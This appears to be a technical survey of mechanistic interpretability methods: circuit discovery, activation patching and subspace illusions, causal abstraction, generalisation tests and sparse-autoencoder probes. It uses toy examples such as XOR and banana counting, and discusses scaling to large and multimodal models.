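Suppose a model sees two pictures and has to say whether exactly one of them contains a banana. This function is known as exclusive or (XOR). Let *A* be 1 if there is a banana in the left picture and *B* be 1 if there is one in the right picture. The model could check whether either picture has a banana and whether both do:

$$(A \text{ or } B) \text{ and not } (A \text{ and } B)$$

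Or it could look for a banana on the left only and a banana on the right only:

$$(A \text{ and not } B) \text{ or } (B \text{ and not } A)$$

| *A* | *B* | Either | Both | Left only | Right only | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

The two methods give the same answer for every picture, so testing on pictures cannot distinguish them, but changing an intermediate value can. Suppose we run the model on a picture with a banana on the left only, but replace one intermediate value with its value from a run with a banana on the right only. If the model uses "either" and "both", it will still answer yes, because "either" is 1 and "both" is 0 in both runs. If it uses "left only" and "right only", replacing "left only" changes it from 1 to 0. "Right only" is already 0,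 so the answer changes to no.

To run this experiment, researchers have to know which activations hold the intermediate value. Often more than one choice fits.

### Counting the rivals in small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check exhaustively. One computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates consistent with their activations, and found 45,543 in total, or about 536 per circuit on average.

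The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate values under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm. So even interventions on intermediate values did not settle which algorithm the network used, because the researchers could choose which neurons to read and which activations to count as 0 or 1.

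As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

These counts include many explanations that differ only slightly, since the same algorithm in a slightly different set of neurons is a separate explanation. XOR also has only four input cases, which rule out very few explanations. When the researchers trained networks to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, but going beyond four functions did not reduce it significantly further.

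A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Each can be joined to the intact earlier layers, so the whole network has at least that many. The problem therefore persists with realistic images, although those last layers had only three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large transformers may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

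*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) provides some evidence from real language models. It reports tests of every subset of the neuron groups that a circuit study would normally present, in models from three families. Rival explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a proof that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. This is partly because there are far more possible circuits than distinguishable test results. Suppose that 40 components each add a fixed amount to the preference for "three", and that the total always lies between −10 and 10. The components form about a trillion subsets. If a test can only distinguish totals that differ by at least 0.01, it has about 2,000 distinguishable results, so on average more than 500 million subsets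 share each result. Real components interact, so the numbers would differ, but a larger model has many more subsets.

When two circuits pass the same test, the model may use both. They would then not be rivals, and either one alone would be incomplete. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a case in Llama-2 7B in which interchangeable pathways write the answer at the same time. The interchangeable parts that Nikankin and colleagues found in vision-language models may be similar.

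### The subspace illusion

Since features are directions, researchers often patch one direction instead of a whole activation. To patch from picture *A* into picture *B* along a direction *v* of length 1, they compute

$$x_B^{\text{patched}} = x_B + (v^{\top} x_A - v^{\top} x_B)\,v$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that the answer can change to the one for picture *A* even if the model does not represent the difference between the pictures along *v*.

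In a hypothetical model, an MLP's activation consists of two numbers, *p* and *q*. The first, *p*, is 1 for pictures of three bananas and −1 for pictures of two, but no later part of the model uses it. The second, *q*, is 0 for every picture, but if it changed, later layers would add 5*q* to the preference for "three" over "two". Makelov and colleagues call a direction like *p* disconnected and one like *q* dormant. The model counts the bananas by a route that bypasses this MLP, and that route gives a preference of 4.0 for "three".

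Now patch the two-banana picture's activation, (−1, 0), into the three-banana picture's, (1, 0), along the diagonal *v* = (1, 1)/√2. The two projections differ by −√2, so the result is

$$(1, 0) - \sqrt{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}, \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = (0, -1)$$

The patch has changed *q* to −1, a value that no picture produces. This subtracts 5 from the preference, and the model answers "two".

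| Patched part | Activation after patching | Preference for "three" |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 4.0 |
| *p* only | (−1, 0) | 4.0 |
| *q* only | (1, 0) | 4.0 |
| Whole activation | (−1, 0) | 4.0 |
| Diagonal direction | (0, −1) | −1.0 |

Only the diagonal patch changes the answer. It uses the difference in *p* to move *q*, a connection that does not exist when the model runs normally.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing between two names. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction that changes the answer in the intended way when patched. One direction was in an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and another was in the residual stream. The table shows the percentage of the preference for the correct name that each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the average preference reversed.

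| Patched part | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappeared without the disconnected part, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect is weak evidence of what the MLP had learned.

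They expect such directions to be common in MLPs that lie between two communicating parts of a model. GPT-2's MLPs convert 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. Gemma-3-4B's MLPs convert 10,240 into 2,560, so three-quarters of their dimensions also have no effect. This work does not test whether this produces illusions for visual tasks.

### Can a sound explanation fail the same test?

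Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a sound feature can also have a disconnected part, because the inputs can cause variation that later layers happen not to use.

Wu and colleagues' main example is a toy network that copies its input *x*, taken from Makelov and colleagues' own paper. Its hidden layer is (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the middle number plus the last one. The last number clearly carries the signal, but when Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of its direction, patching kept only 20% of its effect. With *x* changing from 1 to 5, the output reached 1.8 instead of 5, so the test classifies the obviously correct direction as an illusion.

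The 20% depends on not rescaling what is left of the direction. The patching formula requires a length of 1. Rescaled to that length, the remaining part is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and patching along it changes the output by

$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{5}} \times \sqrt{5} = 4$$

This is the full effect, so the correct direction passes. However, the illusory direction in the same network leaves the same part, so it passes too. This network is too simple to show whether the test works, because its output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer. Wu and colleagues' general argument doesn't depend on the example.

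They also criticise the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as finding nothing. They note that a fall in the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as removing about 50% of the preference, even though the model's answer would stay the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components can share a signal, so three with effects of this size could change the answer together.

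Both sides conclude that the MLP in GPT-2 has little to do with the position of the names, so they disagree more about terminology than about the model. Makelov and colleagues' experiments show that a successful patch is not enough to locate a feature, especially when the researchers learned the direction by optimising for that success. Wu and colleagues are right that a disconnected part is not enough reason to dismiss a direction. The MLP direction is more doubtful because patching the whole MLP failed and patching a direction succeeded with random weights.

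### Matching almost any algorithm to almost any network

A similar problem affects claims that a network implements a whole algorithm. Causal abstraction makes such claims precise by mapping the network's activations to the algorithm's intermediate values. The algorithm describes the network if corresponding interventions on the two have the same effect. Researchers measure this by how often the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts after an intervention.

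*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that does the task, if there is no limit on the map between them. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for digital images, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order. It also assumes that each layer preserves all the information about the input and can lead to any output.

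If a layer's activation still identifies the exact pair of pictures, a sufficiently flexible map can calculate "left only" from it, even if the network never does. To change the value of "left only", the map can select any activation that produces the answer the algorithm requires. The network only has to preserve the input and respond to the change, because the map does the computing.

The experiments used three kinds of map. The first read neurons directly, the second could rotate the activations, and the third was a neural network that applied a non-linear but reversible transformation. The task was to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relationship. In a trained network, the rotation worked less well in the last layer, while the non-linear map worked almost perfectly in every layer. The non-linear map still achieved over 80% on an untrained network.

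The researchers then tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the task of choosing a name. Only the two largest models learned the task, but a non-linear map could match the algorithm almost perfectly to untrained versions of all four. These results go beyond the proof because the proof assumes that the network can do the task.

In practice, even flexible maps do not always work. For one algorithm in the first task, accuracy stayed near 50% with all three maps. In the name task, a map learned with one set of names worked poorly on different names. With linear maps, the match in the largest model became nearly perfect only when the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot use it to formally justify preferring linear maps.

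*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) compares the proof to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that physical systems implement computations too easily under loose definitions. The paper accepts that a match found without restricting the map can count as implementation in a minimal sense, because it gives a way to control the network. But a good explanation should also help predict what the network does with new inputs. A map unrelated to how the network works is unlikely to do this, so researchers need to restrict which maps they accept.

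Linear maps are a common choice, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses only those that cannot amplify activations. But such rules could exclude a real non-linear mechanism. They also don't guarantee a single answer, since Méloux and colleagues found their 159 matches without using a neural network as the map.

### What steering establishes

Steering means changing a feature to push the model towards a different answer. If increasing a "three" feature makes Gemma answer "three", the feature can produce that answer when it is that strong. This can be useful for controlling the model, but it does not show that the feature normally produces the answer. The model might usually count another way, as in the two-number example.

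The fact-editing method ROME can make GPT-2 XL say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome by changing the weights of one MLP. Peter Hase and colleagues found that this works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that, in layers 20 to 35, the edit closely resembles a change along one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the effect fell below 0.001 on a scale where 1 is complete success. An edit can therefore succeed by adding a new route to "Rome", without showing where the model stored the original fact.

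The size of the change matters too, because extreme values can activate routes that ordinary inputs never use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that multiplied features by up to 15. It also shows that ordinary values can combine into an unusual state. If all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle.

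Researchers measured how far activations departed from their natural values under three common methods, including sparse autoencoders. A departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate a hidden pathway that produces the answer the researchers expected. To reduce this risk, they added a penalty for unnatural activations when learning which direction to patch. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy.

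The Mars-to-Earth intervention by Yang and colleagues likewise shows only that their chosen features can redirect the answer. Finding that natural changes in the features' strength coincide with changes in the answer would be better evidence of their normal role.

### Evidence that narrows the field

Experiments are most informative when the rival explanations predict different results. In the two-picture task, the two methods give different answers when researchers replace "left only" in a run with one banana, but both give "no" when researchers remove both bananas. Researchers can work out cases where the predictions differ before running the model, which also prevents them from choosing an interpretation to fit the outcome.

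Researchers should choose the map from activations to intermediate values using one set of pictures, then test it unchanged on others. Running the same search on an untrained model is a useful control. If the search finds "left only" just as easily there, success in the trained model is weak evidence that training produced that mechanism. Patching the whole component and keeping activations close to natural values would help detect the kind of illusion that Makelov and colleagues found.

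A model's mistakes can also be informative. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* summarises three conditions for part of a system to represent something. The part must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the thing. Suppose a model counting bananas answers "three" for a picture of four. If the model uses a proposed number feature, that feature should usually indicate three for that picture. If it indicates four, either the error happens later or the model doesn't rely on that feature.

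Simplicity can help choose between the remaining explanations, but Méloux and colleagues found that it could not single one out in their experiments. They question whether one extra neuron is enough reason to reject an entirely different mechanism. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that a perfect match under interventions does not show where in the network each value is represented.

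### Several explanations at different levels

Some explanations can be true together because they answer different questions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three levels of explanation from the neuroscientist David Marr. For a model that counts the bananas in a picture, one level describes the goal, which is to report how many there are. Another describes the algorithm, such as detecting each banana and adding them up. The lowest describes the matrix multiplications that carry out that algorithm.

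The size of the units can also change how general a circuit appears. Two tasks can use the same MLP but different neurons in it, so Li and Subramani could be right that circuits of whole components are general while circuits of neurons are specific to a task.

This doesn't resolve the XOR case, where both explanations describe an algorithm for the same behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each model has a single ideal explanation in terms of the structure it has learned. Méloux and colleagues are less sure that one can be found. They point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make the same experimental predictions.

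Whether the choice matters depends on the goal. Either XOR algorithm is enough to predict the answers to the two-picture question. But someone who wants to stop the model from recognising when a banana is only on the left, without affecting the right, needs to know whether the model has a separate "left only" value to remove.

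## Applying an explanation to new inputs

An explanation of a model should help people predict its behaviour on unseen inputs. New inputs can also distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions on familiar ones. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from machine translation, where a model might choose a gendered word by using gender directly or by using a profession as a proxy for it. Both explanations hold up when researchers repeat the analysis, and they differ only in their predictions for unfamiliar inputs.

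### Running the test

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this kind of test on the explanations that language models give of their own answers. A second model, the predictor, sees a question, the first model's answer and a related question. It then predicts how the first model will answer the related question, once without the explanation and once with it. If the predictor's accuracy is *p₀* without the explanation and *p₁* with it, the normalised gain is

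$$G = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.3, so the explanation removed 30% of the errors. A negative gain means the explanation was misleading. Across 18 models, gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, but about 5 to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

The choice of new questions affects the result. Changing one detail at a time doesn't test how details interact, while a very different question may test the predictor's knowledge of the world instead of what the explanation adds. Mayne and colleagues used real records, such as descriptions of patients, that differed from the original in at most two features.

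The same procedure would work for a circuit diagram. Both predictors, whether people or models, should see the same pictures, questions and sample of the model's earlier answers. The baseline should also include simple signals available without access to the model's activations, such as the type of picture, the length of the answer and the probability the model assigns to that answer. Otherwise evaluators might credit the circuit with revealing that a picture is crowded, which is visible without it.

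A plausible explanation written by someone who has not looked inside the model would be a useful control. Mayne and colleagues used a similar control, taking explanations from other models that had given the same answer, and found that the original model's explanations were more helpful.

### Simplified models that failed on new inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, showed that a simplified model can look accurate until the inputs change. They trained small transformers to close brackets in the right order, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The transformers were almost always right on new arrangements of brackets, but about 75% accurate when the nesting was deeper than in training.

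The researchers then simplified the attention head that finds which bracket needs closing. One method kept only the few directions in which the head's queries and keys varied most. Another replaced each query and key with the nearest one from a fixed set of typical examples. A third made the head attend only to its highest-scoring position.

With only four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, it was often wrong where the original was right. The method based on typical queries and keys had the same problem, so either method would lead someone to underestimate the original model. The third method matched the original on new arrangements but did slightly better than it on deeper nesting, so it would lead someone to overestimate the original.

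The simplified queries and keys seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions. The researchers also chose the directions and typical vectors using training data, where those distinctions mattered less.

Larger models trained on Java code gave similar results. Simplifying their heads changed more predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java, although deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference. The gap between Java and the other languages was largest when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the program. For these words, simplifying one head reduced agreement with the original model to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages.

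These models were still small, and the researchers simplified only one part at a time. An attribution graph simplifies every MLP at once, using transcoders trained on a particular collection of images and text. A transcoder that reproduces activations well for photographs could therefore lose distinctions that matter for charts.

### Circuits on new prompt formats

Changing the form of a prompt can also make an explanation fail. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small chooses a name by finding the names in the sentence, discarding any that occurs twice and giving the one that is left. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added sentences to the prompts so that the correct name was repeated too. The explanation leaves no name to choose when both names occur twice, but GPT-2 small still preferred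 the correct one about 89% of the time.

| Times the correct name occurs | Model's preference for it | Circuit's preference for it | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did better than the model because the ablation left the heads that detect repeated names with information about only one name, the second "John". The circuit therefore always suppressed John. In the intact model, these heads receive information about both names. When the researchers searched for new circuits on the longer prompts, they found all the original heads again, with some extra connections. The original explanation had identified the right heads for the new prompts but described their function incorrectly.

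*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested how often a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. Across 136 pairs of versions, the circuits from both versions transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B had to identify the object in a given box. A circuit found on questions about the first object listed had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that object but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

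Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found two groups of verb-agreement sentence templates whose circuits in GPT-2 small shared almost no connections. Since nobody can test every wording, they doubt that researchers can find a complete circuit for a task.

Low overlap between two circuits doesn't by itself show that the model uses different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared circuits for copying common and rare tokens in five small models. The circuits looked different, but connections found only for tokens of one frequency also helped the models copy tokens of other frequencies. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to reach at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Running a circuit on the new inputs is therefore better than relying on a comparison of two diagrams.

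### Predicting hallucinations from an attribution graph

Damianos and colleagues also tried to predict hallucinations in Gemma-3-4B from the shape of its attribution graphs. They used 150 answers to image questions from HaloQuest, a dataset designed to provoke hallucinations. GPT-5 labelled 100 of the answers as hallucinated and 50 as correct.

Damianos and colleagues summarised each graph with five numbers:

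- the average number of nodes on a path
- the number of layers a path spans
- the distance between tokens at the two ends of a path
- how evenly activation is spread over the features
- the share of activation in the strongest feature

The average differences were small. The distance between tokens was 69.6 for correct answers and 64.5 for hallucinations, and the strongest feature's share was 5.0% and 5.3%, respectively.

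A simple classifier using all five numbers had an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.68, meaning it gave a randomly chosen hallucination a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer 68% of the time. The 150 answers form 5,000 such pairs, and the classifier ordered about 3,400 of them correctly. Random guessing would average 0.5, but the researchers' random baseline scored 0.55, which shows how much chance can affect results in a sample this small.

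A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.59 to 0.77 for a sample of this size. The graphs probably contain some information about hallucinations, but the classifier could be anything from barely useful to fairly good. The labels add more uncertainty, because the classifier may learn to predict GPT-5's mistakes if GPT-5 tends to misjudge one kind of answer.

The bigger problem is the lack of a strong simple baseline. The most influential measure was the distance between tokens, which could depend on the length of the answer. If hallucinated answers were shorter, counting words might detect them just as well. Damianos and colleagues do not claim that their method matches detectors that use the model's output. Comparing the graph measures with answer length and the model's own probabilities would show whether tracing adds anything to these simpler signals, which take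 much less computation.

### Circuits as predictors of errors

Some studies of text models have included such baselines. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on sums written in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87% for digits, 36% for English words and 7% for Italian words. For each model, they found the 1% of neurons most important for sums in digits, then measured how much the model relied on those neurons for each sum in words.

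The model nearly always got a sum expressed in words wrong when it hardly used these neurons. Greater use made a correct answer more likely but did not guarantee one, so circuit use was a better predictor of failure than of success. In Llama-3.1-8B, circuit use accounted for 11.0% of the variation in correctness for English, compared with 11.9% for the model's uncertainty about the next token. For Spanish, the figures were 5.3% and 20.4%. Circuit use added some information in every language, but uncertainty alone was at least as good a predictor as circuit use alone.

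*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao et al., 2025) reports better results with activations that hold a task's intermediate values. The researchers copied these activations from a new prompt into familiar prompts that the model had answered correctly, and checked whether this had the expected effect on the answer. If it didn't, they predicted that the model's answer to the new prompt was wrong.

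One task was to decide whether an item's price fell within a given range. On familiar prompts, this method had an AUC of 0.907, while an ordinary classifier trained on the last token's activations had 0.955. When the researchers replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, the classifier's AUC fell to 0.627, but this method's fell only to 0.856. Using the model's confidence as the predictor gave an AUC of at most 0.631. This method performed best on eight of the ten changes the researchers tested.

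However, a feature that predicts a model's behavior isn't necessarily part of the mechanism that produces it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers on strings of brackets that fitted two rules equally well. A model could check either that the brackets were properly nested or that equal numbers opened and closed. Attention heads with certain patterns on the training strings predicted which rule a model would follow when the two disagreed. But disrupting attention in models with one type of these heads made the models follow the nesting rule more often, so those heads had been reducing use of the nesting rule even though they predicted it.

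The same experiments show that ablation can mislead when it is tested only on familiar inputs. Making the attention uniform reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but had large effects on new ones. Components that seem unnecessary for clean pictures may likewise be important for cluttered ones.

### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

A probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations to detect something, such as a harmful request. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation, while a sparse-autoencoder probe uses the strengths of a few learned features. If those features match the model's concepts, the sparse-autoencoder probe should learn fewer accidental patterns and work better on unfamiliar inputs.

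In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding sparse-autoencoder probes to five ordinary types of probe improved results on 113 datasets with Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they selected the probe that performed best on a separate validation set, first from the ordinary probes alone and then from both kinds. With plenty of balanced data, they selected sparse-autoencoder probes for 14 datasets, but average performance on the test data fell slightly. Adding these probes did not help when examples were scarce or unbalanced, and in a direct comparison they did no better than linear probes when some labels were wrong. On eight datasets with altered inputs, such as text in another language, linear probes generally did better.

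Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, including some with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Linear probes were nearly perfect even on new requests and jailbreaks. Probes using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. Those using about 20 features fit them and worked on similar test examples, but did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

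The researchers also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. It did worse on unfamiliar requests than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost relevant information. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

In a reply to the post, Sam Marks argued that this was the wrong test. Even a perfect set of features might not produce better probes, because a classifier that uses only a few concepts won't necessarily work better on new data. He thinks a fairer test would let a person read the feature labels and exclude features that should not affect the answer, such as gender when a classifier guesses people's jobs from their biographies. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a version of this in which an AI model chose the features. When the task was to detect the phrase "living room",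 keeping only the most relevant of eight features raised AUC on altered inputs by 0.024.

Another defence is that these features are more useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. *Position* (2025) points out that the negative results mostly concern concepts researchers had chosen in advance. The Google DeepMind team used learned features to find an unexpected difference in formatting between their harmful and harmless examples, which a probe could have detected instead of harm. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also reveal flaws in datasets, so learned features should be compared with those methods for discovery too.

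There is also direct evidence that the features themselves can be wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested found only 7 to 9% of these features, though they accounted for about 71% of the variance.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows that linear probes can also fail on new combinations of familiar concepts when a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions. A probe trained on pictures of bananas with plates and of plates with cups might fail on a picture of bananas with cups. Cluttered scenes contain many such combinations, so success on simple pictures is not enough evidence that a probe will work on cluttered ones.

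### From single objects to cluttered scenes

Suppose researchers use pictures of one object on a plain background to study how a vision-language model answers "What colour is the banana?" They find a circuit of attention heads that copy colour information from the object's patches to the position where the answer begins. The circuit has a faithfulness of 0.9, and they want to use it to predict the model's mistakes on kitchen photographs, charts and pictures that contain text.

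The clean pictures show only one object, so the model doesn't have to select which object's colour to report, and the circuit found on them may lack the heads that make this selection. Salazar and colleagues found that the route can differ between plain shapes and photographs, which is another reason for caution.

The researchers should write down the explanation's predictions before they run the model on the new pictures:

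| Change | Prediction | Result that would show the explanation to be oversimplified |
|---|---|---|
| Move the banana or change the background | Same answer | The answer changes |
| Put a red apple beside the banana | "Yellow" | The model answers "red" |
| Replace the photograph with a chart that has a blue bar labelled "banana", and ask for the bar's colour | "Blue" | The model answers "yellow" |
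| Put a sticker with the word "green" on the banana | "Yellow" | The model answers "green" |
| List the permitted colours in the question | Same answer, using the same heads | Ablating those heads no longer changes the answer |

Researchers should test each change on many pictures, because one surprising answer could be a fluke. They should also combine changes, because a sticker might mislead the model only when the picture is crowded.

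A mistake by the model doesn't in itself show that the explanation is oversimplified, because the test is whether the explanation predicts the model's actual answer, right or wrong. If the explanation had been that the heads copy the colour of the largest object, it would have correctly predicted the model's wrong answer, "red", for a banana beside a much larger apple.

To compare the explanation with a baseline, two groups of people could predict whether the model will answer correctly. Both groups see the pictures, some of the model's earlier answers and its confidence in each new one, but only one group has the circuit diagram and its description. The results might look like this, with invented figures for 200 pictures of each type:

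| Pictures | Correct predictions without the explanation (%) | Correct predictions with the explanation (%) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 95 | 96 | 0.20 |
| Cluttered scenes | 70 | 82 | 0.40 |
| Charts | 65 | 58 | −0.20 |
| Text in the image | 60 | 60 | 0.00 |

The explanation helps with cluttered scenes, seems to mislead people about charts and adds nothing for text. The gain of 0.20 for single objects comes from only two more correct predictions out of 200, so it means little. An accuracy of 65% on 200 pictures has a margin of error of nearly 7 percentage points, so the researchers should repeat the test before concluding that the explanation misleads people about charts.

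If the sticker changes the model's answer to "green", researchers can look for what the explanation left out, for example by running the circuit on the same picture with everything else ablated. If the circuit still outputs "yellow", something outside it probably produced the error, perhaps heads that read text. Restoring those heads should then bring back "green". If a sticker that people can read doesn't change the model's answer, the encoder may have lost the word. Researchers could check this with a classifier, as with the six-fingered hand.

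If the researchers added charts to their original pictures and searched for a new circuit that covers both, a high score for that circuit could be misleading. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B, where a circuit found on a mixture of sums and questions about boxes had a faithfulness of 0.92 on the sums and 0.70 on the boxes. Circuits found on each task alone scored −0.17 and 0.12 on the other task, and the mixed circuit consisted almost entirely of connections from those two circuits. A circuit for photographs and charts could likewise be two separate mechanisms in one diagram, so someone using it to predict answers about maps would need to test it on maps first.

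## Choosing a method for models too large to trace in full

The largest models in which Nikankin and colleagues found visual circuits have 12 billion parameters. The open model GLM-5.2 has 743 billion. Its size is only one reason why nobody has traced it in full. The number of tokens in the input, the number of features that need labels and the number of prompts needed to support a general claim all add to the cost. For attribution graphs, the total is roughly

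$$C \approx C_{\text{train}} + P\,\big(c_{\text{trace}} + F\,c_{\text{label}}\big)$$

Here *C_train* is the computation needed to train the transcoders, *P* is the number of prompts, *c_trace* is the computation needed for one graph, *F* is the number of features in a graph that are not yet labelled, and *c_label* is the computation needed to label one feature. *C_train* and *c_trace* grow with model size, and *c_trace* also grows with input length. For Gemma-3-4B, finding examples for the labels took 60 times as much computation as building the graph, so building graphs faster would hardly have reduced the total.

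### What scaled to Chinchilla 70B

In an early test of circuit analysis on a large model, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how Chinchilla, a text model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions (*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, 2023). The model has to identify the right answer and then find the letter that goes with it.

Activation patching and inspecting attention patterns worked on Chinchilla much as they had on small models. Researchers used them to narrow the model's 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs down to a small set that directly affects the answer, including heads that attend to the letter of the correct answer.

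Explaining those heads was harder. The researchers could compress the heads' queries and keys without harming performance on ordinary questions, and the compressed versions seemed to represent an item's place in a list, such as "second". But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, list position explained only part of what the heads did. The researchers had been able to find the components in a large model, but their explanation was too simple to account for the new labels, and more computing power would not have fixed that.

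### Several images, video and audio

Gemma-3-4B turns each image into 256 visual tokens, so eight images produce 2,048 and raise the number of component-and-position pairs from about 89 million to 713 million. A minute of video at one frame per second would produce 15,360 visual tokens and 5.3 billion such pairs. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026) explains that the computation in standard attention grows with the square of the number of tokens. The minute of video has 60 times as many visual tokens as one image, and therefore 3,600 times as many pairs of visual tokens.

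Attribution patching still needs only three passes, although each takes longer. The results are also harder to interpret. A banana that stays on the table for a minute appears in 60 frames, and its influence on the answer may be split into hundreds of small contributions that pruning could remove.

Published work on video mostly traces broad pathways. Kim, Kim and Han (2025), in *Map the Flow*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model that receives eight frames of 144 tokens each. They blocked attention between groups of tokens and measured how the answer changed. In the first half of the layers, blocking attention from each frame to earlier frames reduced accuracy on questions the model had answered correctly, by 18% for scene changes and 61% for counting moving objects. The model therefore combines information across frames in these layers. In later layers, the information moves to the question's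 tokens and then to the last token.

The researchers usually had to block attention in nine neighbouring layers at once to get clear effects, because information could get around a narrower block. Their results therefore identify a route between groups of tokens, but not the heads and neurons that carry the information.

*CircuitProbe* (2025) also analyses video models, but its two "circuits" are analysis procedures, not sets of components. *SPOD* (November 2026) summarised what researchers knew about how these models process time, and it too described layers and flows between frames. There seems to be no published circuit of heads and neurons for a video task.

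Audio has been studied in more detail. In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) applied Nikankin and colleagues' approach to two models, Qwen2-Audio-7B and an 8-billion-parameter version of Ultravox. They gave each model a recording and a text that contradicted each other, for example about whether certain stations were open or closed. To reach a faithfulness above 0.8, a circuit needed 20% of the components in Qwen and 10% in Ultravox. Audio circuits were generally less faithful than text circuits of the same size, so the models seem to spread audio processing over more components.

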